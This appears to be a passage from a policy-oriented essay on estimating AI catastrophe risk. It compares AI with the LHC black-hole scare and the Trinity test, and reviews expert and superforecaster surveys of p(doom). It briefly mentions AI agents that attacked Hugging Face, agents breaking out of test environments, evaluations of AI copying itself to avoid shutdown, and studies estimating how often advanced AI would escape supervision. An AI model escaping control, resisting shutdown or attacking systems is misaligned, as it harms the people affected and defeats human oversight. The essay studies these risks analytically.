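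The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

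One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such drop. A small effect remains possible, but the evidence as a whole is against it.

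Hoes and Gilardi measured ordinary people's opinions just after they had read a few headlines. The distraction that *Nature* warned about could still affect legislators' time, research funders' budgets and newspaper space, all of which are limited. No experiment has tested this in a parliament. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that attention to existential risk probably hasn't diverted these resources from present harms, though many of the forum's readers already worry about extinction.

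Vermeer points out that the development practices that would reduce the chance of extinction also reduce lesser harms that are more certain to occur, so policymakers can address both at once. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would involve a trade-off. Only a very large danger could justify it, and a government that spent two years negotiating one would have less time to deal with problems such as biased hiring software.

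## Does the Large Hadron Collider scare show that AI fears are unfounded?

In September 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, started up the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring that smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. Some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Opponents filed lawsuits, newspapers ran frightening headlines and eminent scientists offered reassurance. The feared disaster did not happen. People who think the fears about AI are exaggerated can reasonably ask why those fears should turn out differently.

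The main difference is that physicists could point to billions of years of similar collisions in nature, and nobody can point to a comparable record for AI. The physicists also made mistakes in their safety argument more than once before it became convincing. Officials who have to judge an expert's very low or very high estimate of the risk of catastrophe can learn from those mistakes.

### What people were afraid of

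The scare began at a smaller machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island, New York. The law professor Eric Johnson, in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), traces it to a July 1999 letter in *Scientific American*, in which a reader named Walter Wagner raised the danger of black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it was not credible that RHIC would make any. He added that the machine might conceivably make something else, "strangelets", but that a disaster was "not plausible". His reply prompted more worried questions, and Brookhaven, the laboratory that built RHIC, asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the dangers.

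Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999), considered three possible disasters. One was that a microscopic black hole, a region where gravity is so strong that nothing can escape, might settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it.

A strangelet is a hypothetical speck of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary matter. If it were stable and had a negative charge, it might attract atomic nuclei and convert them until the whole planet had become strange matter. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small pieces of it would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision would have to be able to make such a piece, and the stable form would have to be negatively charged. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely.

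The third fear was *vacuum decay*. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, much as a ball can rest in a hollow halfway down a hill. A violent enough collision might knock a tiny region into the lower state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

### A safety case that kept changing

Jaffe and colleagues thought a rough calculation was enough to assess the risk of black holes. Even on very generous assumptions, gravity in a RHIC collision would be too weak to form one by a factor of about 10²². More powerful machines would come closer, but the researchers called getting anywhere near making one "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

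This assurance lasted two years. The 1999 arithmetic was correct, but the theory behind it might have been incomplete. It assumed that space has three dimensions, which hardly anyone would have questioned. Some theories propose extra dimensions too small for us to notice, and if those exist, gravity could be far stronger at very short distances. In 2001 Giddings and Thomas calculated in *High Energy Colliders as Black Hole Factories* that the LHC, then under construction, might in that case produce black holes in large numbers. Giddings suggested a rate of about one per second.

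CERN's next review was Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003), *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*. According to Johnson, its six authors accepted that the LHC would make black holes if the new theories were right, but concluded there was no conceivable risk because the black holes would evaporate. Their conclusion relied on *Hawking radiation*. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that quantum effects make black holes leak energy, and that small ones leak fastest, so a black hole from the LHC should vanish almost at once. Nearly all physicists accept the theory, but nobody had observed the radiation.

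A year later, in *On the Universality of the Hawking Effect*, William Unruh and Schützhold described cases in which Hawking's result failed, and these cases did not seem unphysical to them. They concluded that whether real black holes emit the radiation "remains an open question". CERN could not easily ignore these doubts, because Unruh had helped to establish the theory. But he did not mean them as a warning about the collider, and he later told the *New York Times* that physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate.

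CERN then looked for an argument that would hold even if Hawking was wrong. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, assumed that the black holes did not evaporate and asked how fast they could grow. Their answer relied on observations of dead stars. CERN's official safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), included it.

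Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, suggests that this sequence of confident conclusions and hasty replacements could be a sign of research aimed at a particular result. Johnson also writes that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation, but this is slightly overstated, because Ellis and colleagues still expected black holes to evaporate and offered the argument from dead stars in case they didn't.

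There are still reasons for suspicion. Most of the scientists who wrote the review worked at CERN, and one of them, John Ellis, later told *Physics World* that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion". The wording also grew stronger as the findings moved up through the organisation, although the evidence stayed the same. Giddings and Mangano had found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which Ellis and colleagues turned into "no conceivable danger". According to Johnson, CERN's scientific policy committee went as far as "proof" in *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, by Braun-Munzinger, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues.

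But a safety case that changes in response to criticism may be improving. The 2008 case, unlike the 2003 one, would hold even if Hawking was wrong.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are particles that reach the Earth from space, some with far more energy than any accelerator can provide. They hit particles almost at rest, whereas the LHC's two beams meet head-on, so a cosmic ray needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision. Only about one ray that energetic reaches each square kilometre of the Earth's surface every half hour.

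Over 4.5 billion years, cosmic rays have caused more than 3 × 10²² collisions on Earth at LHC energies or above. The LHC's two largest detectors were expected to record about 2 × 10¹⁷ in total over the life of the experiment. Ellis and colleagues calculate that the Earth has therefore undergone the equivalent of about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes. The Sun, which is much bigger, has undergone about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe about 10³¹. If such collisions destroyed planets or stars, we would not see so many stars intact.

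The same reasoning applies to vacuum decay, since a bubble that started anywhere within range would already have reached us. Jaffe and colleagues cite about 10⁴⁷ natural collisions comparable to RHIC's, while the machine itself would produce 2 × 10¹¹. They put the chance that RHIC would trigger a decay below 2 in 10³⁶.

However, the cosmic-ray argument has a gap for black holes. When a cosmic ray hits something at rest, whatever the collision creates keeps moving at great speed. At the LHC, the motion of the two beams largely cancels out, so a new particle could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth even if it started fast, so the Earth's survival is good evidence against dangerous charged black holes. But a neutral black hole might pass straight through the planet and out into space, so cosmic rays could have made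 billions of them without any staying here.

Giddings and Mangano therefore needed something dense enough to catch a fast, neutral black hole, and used white dwarfs and neutron stars, the collapsed remains of dead stars. They calculated the fastest a black hole could grow inside the Earth and the slowest it could grow inside one of these stars. Both rates depend on the distance at which extra dimensions begin to change the strength of gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole in the Earth would not grow significantly before the Sun died. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of these reassurances applies whatever the distance is.

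This reasoning is impressive, but some of its steps are open to dispute. Strong magnetic fields around dense stars can weaken incoming cosmic rays, and Johnson notes that the argument ultimately depended on eight suitable white dwarfs. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga objected that a smaller black hole might slip through even those, and suggested raising the collider's energy in stages. Giddings and Mangano answered another of Plaga's objections but, according to Johnson, not this one. Physics World reported that Wagner and a colleague had sued in Hawaii to stop the collider. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so it never ruled on the physics. Johnson has proposed ways for judges to assess such claims.

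To assess the risk from strangelets, physicists used evidence from the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron in the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times at energies like those of earlier accelerators, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several ways this kind of evidence could be misleading. For instance, fast-moving strangelets might break up before they could do any harm. Those objections did not affect the separate theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets don't exist.

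Brookhaven's safety argument had another flaw, which Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety for the same reason as humanity's record of false alarms: only survivors can look back. They repaired the argument by using the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe, but the Earth formed fairly late. On this basis they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, so Brookhaven's conclusion still held.

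The survival of white dwarfs is better evidence that the LHC is safe than the fact that nothing has happened since 2008. Ellis told colleagues before the start-up that within a few weeks everyone would know the safety group had been right. But in the least favourable case that Giddings and Mangano examined, a black hole would take at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth. About 17 years of collisions can't rule that out, but the white dwarfs can. A skeptic who says of AI that "they switched on the collider and we're all still here" is therefore relying on the weakest part of the physicists' case.

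### When the reasoning itself is wrong

An expert who puts a risk at one in a billion has normally calculated it on the assumption that the reasoning is correct. The philosophers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much difference that assumption can make. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

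where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The expert's report supplies only P(X|A). The second half of the formula covers *argument failure*, the possibility that the reasoning behind the estimate is wrong.

In their example, a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is just one in a thousand. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the experts made a mistake.

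One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. On the other hand, physics may be less prone to error than medicine, and a widely watched safety review gets more checking than an ordinary paper.

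The argument can fail in three places. The *theory* may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity produces heat underground. The *model*, which applies the theory to a particular case, may leave something out. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release 4 to 8 megatons. They had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons, spreading fallout that killed a Japanese fisherman. The *calculation* may contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

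If theory, model and calculation are each 99.9% likely to be adequate, the argument as a whole is about 99.7% likely to be sound. Arguments with more steps are more likely to contain an error. In one influential paper on RHIC, it took around 30 steps to reach an upper bound of about two in a billion per year on the risk from strangelets. If each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that bound. An error would make the bound largely uninformative, but it would not mean that the collider was dangerous.

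A second argument helps if it does not depend on the same assumptions as the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for arguing this way. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case the ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If they lose their charge as well, the survival of the dead stars shows that they grow too slowly to matter.

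Even so, Ord and colleagues thought that the 2008 review did not settle the question. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, not counting the loss of all future generations. If society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths for the sake of the experiment, and the safety argument had only a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong, the risk would be acceptable only if the chance of disaster, given a faulty argument, was below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to be confident that it was this low.

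### Does this forbid dropping a pencil?

Nobody can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. If a tiny chance of error makes an experiment look reckless, the same reasoning might seem to rule out every action.

Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way a dropped pencil could end the world. Not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. They did not cancel out for the collider, because physicists had described a specific way that running it might do harm and no comparable way that leaving it off would.

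Some defenders of the LHC blurred this distinction. One physicist told the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule chance the machine "might make dragons that might eat us up", since quantum mechanics allows almost anything. Johnson calls this a straw man, because the critics were worried about a particular mechanism drawn from published physics, not a generic quantum fluke. Dismissing a warning about AI on the ground that anything is possible is the same mistake if the warning includes a mechanism, because such a warning deserves an answer. Warnings without a mechanism deserve hardly any attention.

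A more serious difficulty is that the result depends heavily on the probability people know least about, P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. The worked example used one in a thousand, which gave a total of one in a million. Using one in a million instead gives a total of about two in a billion, close to the experts' original estimate.

For the LHC, the lower figure is not absurd, because even if physicists were mistaken about white dwarfs, the black holes would be dangerous only if extra dimensions existed and the black holes were stable, neutral and fast-growing. The formula is a good reason to distrust "one in a billion", but it can't give the right number.

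Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may also be flawed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that readers should then accept the report's estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that they are right would still raise the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

### The formula also lowers very high estimates

Allowing for the possibility that an estimate rests on a flawed argument raises very low estimates, because almost any other number is higher. By the same logic, it lowers very high estimates, and it changes those in the middle of the range much less.

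Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone argues AI will cause human extinction with 90% probability. A listener finds the argument clever but thinks it only 30% likely to be sound, and would put the risk at 5% on other grounds if it is unsound. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7, or about 31%. That is still alarming, but it is about a third of the original figure. If the listener thought the argument only 3% likely to be sound, the result would be under 8%.

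Suppose someone else argues that the risk is only 0.1%. A second listener thinks this argument is 70% likely to be sound, and would also put the risk at 5% if it fails. This listener should then put the risk at about 1.6%, sixteen times what the argument claimed. The two arguments' estimates differ by a factor of 900, but the two listeners' estimates differ by a factor of about 20. The listeners still disagree, but neither can dismiss the other as irrational.

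An official can apply this without doing any algebra. When an adviser gives an extremely high or low probability, the official can ask how likely the argument behind it is to be wrong, and what the adviser would believe if it were. An adviser who can't answer the second question probably hasn't considered how likely the argument is to be wrong.

### Which of the collider's advantages does AI have?

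Physicists did not know whether extra dimensions exist, but they understood well how charged particles slow down in rock and how dense matter behaves, and they based the 2008 safety case largely on that knowledge. AI has no comparable theory. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's errors in predicting text will shrink as they add computing power, but they can't use these forecasts to predict what goals the model will acquire or whether it will follow instructions when nobody is watching.

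AI also lacks an equivalent of cosmic rays, which reach energies far above the LHC's. Because of them, more powerful collisions than CERN planned had already happened in nature without disaster. A new leading AI model may be more capable than any before it, so the record of earlier models is only a partial guide to its risks. Some people suggest human intelligence as a natural experiment, since its arrival went badly for many other species. But no other species designed humans, trained them or could switch them off, so the comparison is limited evidence about AI.

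CERN also faced a single decision about a single machine. If someone had found a fatal flaw in the safety case, its governing council could have removed the danger by leaving the collider off. No one has that power over AI, because several companies and countries are developing it and nobody can recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

AI risk estimates are in one respect easier to check than collider risk estimates. AI systems misbehave on a small scale quite often, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, whereas a collider disaster would probably have come without any smaller disasters beforehand. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common accidents wherever it makes predictions about them. People who expect AI to seize resources and people who expect it to stay under control can both predict how often agents will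 break out of test environments. The results would not prove who is right about extinction, but they would show whose view of the technology is more accurate.

Another difference is that AI experts disagree with one another about the danger, whereas Johnson found particle physicists apparently united in saying that black holes posed none. The most prominent critics of the collider were an astrophysicist, a chaos theorist and a mathematics professor. An official in 2008 could have deferred to the particle physicists, with some allowance for their stake in the project.

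The collider scare is therefore a good reason not to believe every frightening story that comes with equations. But it is poor evidence that AI is safe, because AI has no counterpart to the evidence that settled the collider question. The lack of such evidence doesn't show that AI is dangerous either, but it means neither side can claim the confidence that physicists eventually earned.

### Trinity and the "Compton constant"

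Decades before the collider, physicists checked whether an atomic bomb could destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether the bomb's heat might start a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air, which would then spread around the planet. Hans Bethe soon concluded that it could not, because the hot air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. The Manhattan Project exploded its first bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. In a fuller report on the calculation in 1946, Teller and two colleagues reached the same conclusion, though they still thought the argument complicated enough to deserve further work.

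In May 2025 Tegmark, who had helped find the flaw in the collider argument twenty years earlier, told the *Guardian* that AI companies should similarly calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence before building one. He said it was not enough for them to say they felt good about it. He named this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project.

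The name comes from a story that may not be true. According to an interview published in 1959, Compton went ahead only because the calculated chance of disaster was slightly below three in a million. Bethe later rejected this account and insisted that there had never been any real chance of igniting the atmosphere, so the famous figure may not have come from a calculation.

Bethe's problem was also much easier than the one facing AI companies. He had to compare the energy that the reaction would produce with the energy that the air would lose, whereas nobody knows which quantities to compare for AI. Even his success didn't guarantee that similar methods would work on the next problem, since weapons designers with the same sort of training badly underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test.

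Tegmark's own attempt shows the difficulty. He and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how well weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones in four simple games. They estimated that supervision across a large gap in ability would succeed about half the time in the debate game and roughly a tenth of the time in the other three. Tegmark put the chance that a highly advanced AI would escape control at about 90%. The step from games to the fate of humanity is a model in Ord and colleagues' sense, and nobody has tested it. The more one doubts that step, the further the 90% should come down, just as doubt about a company's model should raise its "one in a million" estimate.

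It could still be worth asking companies for the calculation, because publishing it would require them to state their assumptions, and outsiders could then challenge the weakest ones. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team estimate a risk and another argue that the danger is real, with each repeatedly criticising the other's work. Tegmark hopes that if several companies arrived at similar figures, governments would find the political will to agree on safety rules. Similar figures would be much stronger evidence if the companies had reached them independently than if they had all copied the same assumptions.

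### The other "CERN for AI"

Officials may also hear calls for "a CERN for AI", a publicly funded laboratory in which many countries would pool money, researchers and computing power, as European governments did for particle physics in 1954. The proposal is unrelated to the black hole scare. Marcus suggested something like it in 2017, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited CERN as a model at the Paris summit. People can support the idea whether or not they fear a catastrophe. The laboratory would need its own safety reviews if it built the most capable systems.

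## What do experts' probabilities of AI catastrophe tell a policymaker?

Researchers have asked AI experts and skilled forecasters to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, because nobody can calculate it the way physicists calculated the risk from the collider. The median answers for this century range from about 0.1% to 25%, depending on who answered and what counted as a catastrophe. An official can learn from these estimates that many well-informed people think the risk is too large to ignore and that they disagree enormously about its size, but not which of them are right.

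### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 *superforecasters*, people who had forecast short-run questions accurately, and 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and disease. A summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps these totals, but its table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there were more than 80.

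The 169 participants made their own forecasts, then joined teams to debate and revise them. The institute offered money for accuracy and prizes for well-argued reasons. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, it scored the long-run forecasts by how well each person guessed what other participants would say.

| Median estimate for AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
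|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humans die within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |

Only about 30 of the 80 experts specialised in AI, and they were not a cross-section of their field. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about extinction. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 3% is therefore the view of 29 people who were unusually willing to spend months thinking about existential risks.

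Participants who were best at guessing other people's answers gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median probability of extinction was 0.088%. This may not be a reason to trust the lower numbers, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute found no link between accuracy on questions that have since resolved and views about long-run risk.

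Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because they would not soon face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

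Although the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction differed eightfold, both still gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the various threats. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely to cause a catastrophe by 2100, perhaps because they believed AI safety was short of funds.

### Eight weeks of argument

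The institute then tried to find out why people disagreed so much. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The participants read, argued online and met by video for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

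The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants. Even these small changes were partly due to outside events. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

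The two sides understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well, and they disagreed little about the next few years. The organisers looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the groups together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

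The groups disagreed mostly about the longer run. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected it in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

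These differences came from two starting assumptions. Skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected something similar once AI became much more capable than people. They were also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The skeptics were right to be warier of these, because longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. But their own assumption is also weak evidence about a technology that may not behave like earlier ones.

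The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable, and the median worried participant gave 40%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon something terrible might happen. Some of the skeptics objected to being called skeptics. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity would die was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high".

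The study also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A future in which people are comfortable but powerless, which Kulveit and colleagues fear, would not have counted. The organisers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so neither median represents any larger group.

### How the question changes the answer

Larger surveys avoid the problem of small, hand-picked groups, but their results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and gave different people different versions of its question about extinction. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large numbers.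 *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses both figures for comparison.

Other researchers were asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by *human inability to control* future AI systems, and their median was 10%. This and the 5% median for the broader question can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction. The more specific question probably brought a particular story to mind and made it seem more likely. A third version covered only the next 100 years, and its median was 5%, the same as with no time limit.

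Forecasts of timing were just as sensitive to how the question was asked. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When researchers gave probabilities for particular years, their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. When they gave years for particular probabilities, the 50% point was 17 years away.

Members of the public are even more easily swayed. In a survey alongside the 2022 tournament, people who stated the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. The odds version also included examples of very unlikely events, which may have caused some of the difference. A member of the institute's staff expected experts to be less easily swayed but thought they might have been affected too.

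In 2025 Karanam, a researcher at University College London, described a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 10% named misuse. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because someone can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about problems that are almost certain. Some of the people who named malicious use may have had engineered plagues in mind, but few of them said what misuse they meant.

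Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard put a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question to their audience, the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are probably more worried than most. Researchers who fill in surveys may be too, though there is less reason to suspect it. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers thought the AI Impacts questions leaned towards alarm, and noted that funders linked to effective altruism had paid for some of the organisation's work. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

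The November 2026 survey that Sandle reported measured whether researchers wanted a slowdown, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A person could want a slowdown while putting the risk at 2%, or oppose one while putting it at 20%.

### From a definition to a headline

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026, the institute asked them about two futures. In one, progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the other, progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

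In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. As in the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Two estimates are more useful than a single p(doom) because an official can track whether progress is slow or rapid. The experts answered before the July attack on Hugging Face, so their estimates don't reflect it.

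To combine them into one overall estimate, the official would need the probability of each future. The 23% given for rapid progress in the panel's first report was the experts' forecast of what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario had come closest to the truth. This predicts how panellists will vote, which is different from the chance that the scenario happens. The report originally presented the figure as the probability of rapid progress, and a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the wording after critics noticed.

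The same panel put the chance of a "major AI-driven harm event" by 2050 at 62%. An event would qualify if it killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, so the estimate includes events far short of catastrophe.

In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports that the experts gave 18 of them a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to civilisation that can't be measured in money. Hurricane Katrina, which killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005, would have met the financial threshold. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities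 or causing harm "that could kill millions". A reader would not guess from that opening that a purely financial disaster could count.

### The case for ignoring the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that officials should set these estimates aside. They accept that people can sensibly put a probability on a one-off event, but they think nobody can justify these particular probabilities to the people whom the resulting policies would burden. A forecaster might try to justify an estimate with past cases, a theory or a record of accurate forecasts, and they argue that none of these works for AI.

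An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Forecasters have no such class for human extinction caused by AI. They have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but these are little help in estimating how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

A reliable theory can help experts estimate the risk of an event that has no past examples. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how rare large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The risk from AI, by contrast, depends on future inventions and on how governments and companies behave, and no comparable theory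 relates small AI accidents to large ones.

This leaves personal judgement, which a good track record may not be enough to justify. Skill at predicting elections would not make anyone believe a forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land next year. Forecasters' scores also reveal little about how well they judge very unlikely events. If one forecaster always states the true probability and a rival does the same but never goes below 1%, the rival exaggerates a one-in-a-million chance ten-thousandfold. Their scores would still be almost identical, because only a small share of questions concern such unlikely events, and the events hardly ever happen. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell which forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

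Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to spend time forecasting it. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to make the case for it. That is a reasonable principle of government, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

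Their argument is a strong one against treating 3% as a measurement. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the experts mostly supported them with speculation that any thoughtful person might offer. The argument is just as strong against a confident claim that the risk is negligible, which has no reference class or theory behind it either.

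### Can a government do without a number?

Defenders of the estimates reply that a government that refuses to state a probability still acts on one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety measure would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm. The measure is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 5,000. An official who accepts these figures but rejects the measure is acting as though the chance were lower, and nobody can challenge that assumption if it stays unstated.

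Narayanan and Kapoor's own comments show how hard it is to avoid numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had described her p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic. They wrote that 15% is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would be comfortable calling techno-optimistic, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%. They also wrote that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate such risks.

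The reply has limits too. To make the decision in the example, a government doesn't need a precise estimate. It only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below 1 in 5,000. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that are worth having at almost any level of risk. For a costly measure such as a ban, though, officials do have to consider how likely the disaster is, and a bad number may mislead them more than an admission of ignorance. A way to state how much of an estimate reflects ignorance would help.

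### A die with three hidden faces

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) offers one. The brief, published in May by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, borrows from *evidence theory*, a branch of mathematics that treats ignorance separately from chance.

If you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three, you have two kinds of uncertainty about the next roll. *Aleatory uncertainty* is due to chance, which determines the face that comes up. *Epistemic uncertainty* is due to your ignorance of what is on the hidden faces.

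You have seen three of the die's six faces, one with a star and two blank. Evidence theory calls the strength of the evidence that a star will come up *Belief*. It is 1/6, because you know of only one star. *Plausibility* is how far a star is possible given what you know, or what remains after you subtract the evidence against it. It is 4/6, because two faces are blank and the other four could all have stars. If someone insists on a probability, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

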